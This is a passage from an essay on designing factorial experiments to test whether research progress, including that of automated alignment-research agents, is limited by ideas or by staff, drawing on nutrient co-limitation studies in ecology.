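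The experimenters should also check that each addition supplied what they intended. Santos and Hani give an example from schooling in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. Average schooling in developing countries rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but in six out of ten countries in one study, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school couldn't read a few sentences without help. If growth doesn't follow more schooling, skills might not be the constraint, or the schools might not have added many skills. Likewise, a hundred new proposals add few ideas if the team already knows most of them, and ten new hires add little effort if their colleagues spend the year training them.

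### What to count and how long to wait

Experimenters have to decide what counts as a result before the experiment begins. Counting papers would favour teams that split their work into small pieces. A score on a hidden test is better where one exists, and otherwise reviewers can judge the results without knowing what each team was given. Each team should also get a separate rating for progress on the agenda's central problem. Otherwise, the experimenters could conclude that staff is the bottleneck because extra staff produce more of what Bob produces.

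Whether ideas and staff appear to interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose a group produces 10 results with neither addition, 12 with more ideas, 15 with more staff and 18 with both. Ideas add 2 and staff add 5, so without an interaction both should add 7, but they add 8. In percentages, ideas add 20% and staff add 50%, which together predict exactly 18, so the small interaction disappears. Harpole and colleagues warn about this and used the plain amounts to test for interactions. Plain numbers are usually more relevant to a funder who pays for results, but the funder should choose the scale before collecting the data.

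The answer can also depend on when the experiment stops. In one hayed grassland, extra nitrogen raised growth at first, but the benefit disappeared over 17 years, possibly because potassium became scarce. Harpole and colleagues found that longer experiments were more likely to show that each nutrient helped on its own, perhaps because the mix of species had time to change. In research, a three-month trial would be too short for an idea that takes six months to carry out. After several years, the extra staff would have had ideas of their own, so the trial would no longer separate the effect of ideas from the effect of effort. It would make sense to compare the cells at several dates fixed in advance, such as after one and three years.

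### Sub-projects with different limits

Most agendas contain several sub-projects, and adding up their results can hide what limits each one. Suppose an agenda has ten sub-projects that each produce 10 results a year. Nine are limited only by staff, and more staff would raise each to 15. The tenth is limited only by ideas, and more ideas would raise it to 20. The agenda produces 100 results a year with no additions, 110 with more ideas, 145 with more staff and 155 with both.

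By the standard that Harpole and colleagues used for plants, a 10% gain from ideas counts as no response. Staff would look like the agenda's only constraint, even though ideas would double the output of one sub-project and extra staff would not increase it at all. If that sub-project works on the agenda's central problem, a funder who pays only for staff will get many extra results but no progress on that problem.

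Adding up results across sub-projects can also make a research agenda look limited by staff and ideas together when each sub-project has only one limit at a time. For example, one sub-project might respond first to staff and then to ideas, while another responds in the opposite order.

| | Neither added | More ideas | More staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-project A | 10 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
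| Sub-project B | 10 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Average | 10 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The average matches the joint-limitation row in the earlier table, but each sub-project starts with only one bottleneck. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the agenda's totals. The difference matters because giving A more staff and B more ideas would raise the average to 14, while giving both more staff or both more ideas would raise it only to 12.

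Ecologists have found the same problem. Harpole and colleagues cite Danger and colleagues (2008), who showed that a community of species can be co-limited even when each species follows Liebig's law. In the 641 experiments, nitrogen and phosphorus had about equal effects alone, on average, and a much larger effect together, but this average is also ambiguous because individual experiments varied a great deal.

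The remedy is to run all four cells within each type of sub-project and report the results separately. This needs more teams, so it is probably realistic only for a few types. Even then, a sub-project can contain smaller parts with different limits, and dividing further eventually leaves groups too small to measure. It makes sense to stop at the level where someone decides how to allocate funding.

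### The cells that existing studies leave empty

The experiments with automated alignment researchers cover only half of this design. Wen and colleagues compared agents with and without assigned directions, and Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without a human idea to start from. Both studies varied ideas and kept effort the same, which fills the "neither" and "more ideas" cells. Neither repeated the comparison with a larger team, so the "more staff" and "both" cells are empty.

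Wen and colleagues plotted each team's best score against the total hours worked, and Chen and colleagues plotted theirs against the number of methods tried, so these curves still give some information about effort. One could compare the score halfway along each curve with the score at the end to see what the extra effort added. But the agents had already learned from the first half when they began the second, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of having twice as many agents from the start. Because a best score never goes down, the curves also can't show whether extra effort did harm.

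Other studies added either an idea or effort, but not both. Epoch AI added an idea by giving one agent the text of the paper it was trying to match. Kirgis and colleagues added effort by restarting an agent whenever it stopped early. These experiments used different models on different problems, so their results can't be combined into one table.

Filling all four cells would be fairly cheap. Suppose each team works for 48 hours and has five agents, or ten in the larger-team cells. At the running cost that Chen and colleagues report, ten teams in each cell would cost about $58,000, plus the ideas and the training hardware. Weak-to-strong supervision would be a good first problem, because agents without assigned directions tended to try the same few approaches. If that held them back, doubling the number of agents should help much more when they are assigned different directions.

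Chen and colleagues tried human ideas as starting points on seven alignment failures, and the assigned ideas made no difference, so these problems would make a useful contrast. If the ideas still made no difference with twice as many agents, that would be good evidence that a shortage of ideas doesn't limit progress on problems of this type, at least for agents that have read the literature. On problems without a score, people would have to judge the results of all 40 teams. If reviewers are scarce, the "both" cell would suffer first because it produces the most to review, and the experiment would understate how much ideas and staff help each other.
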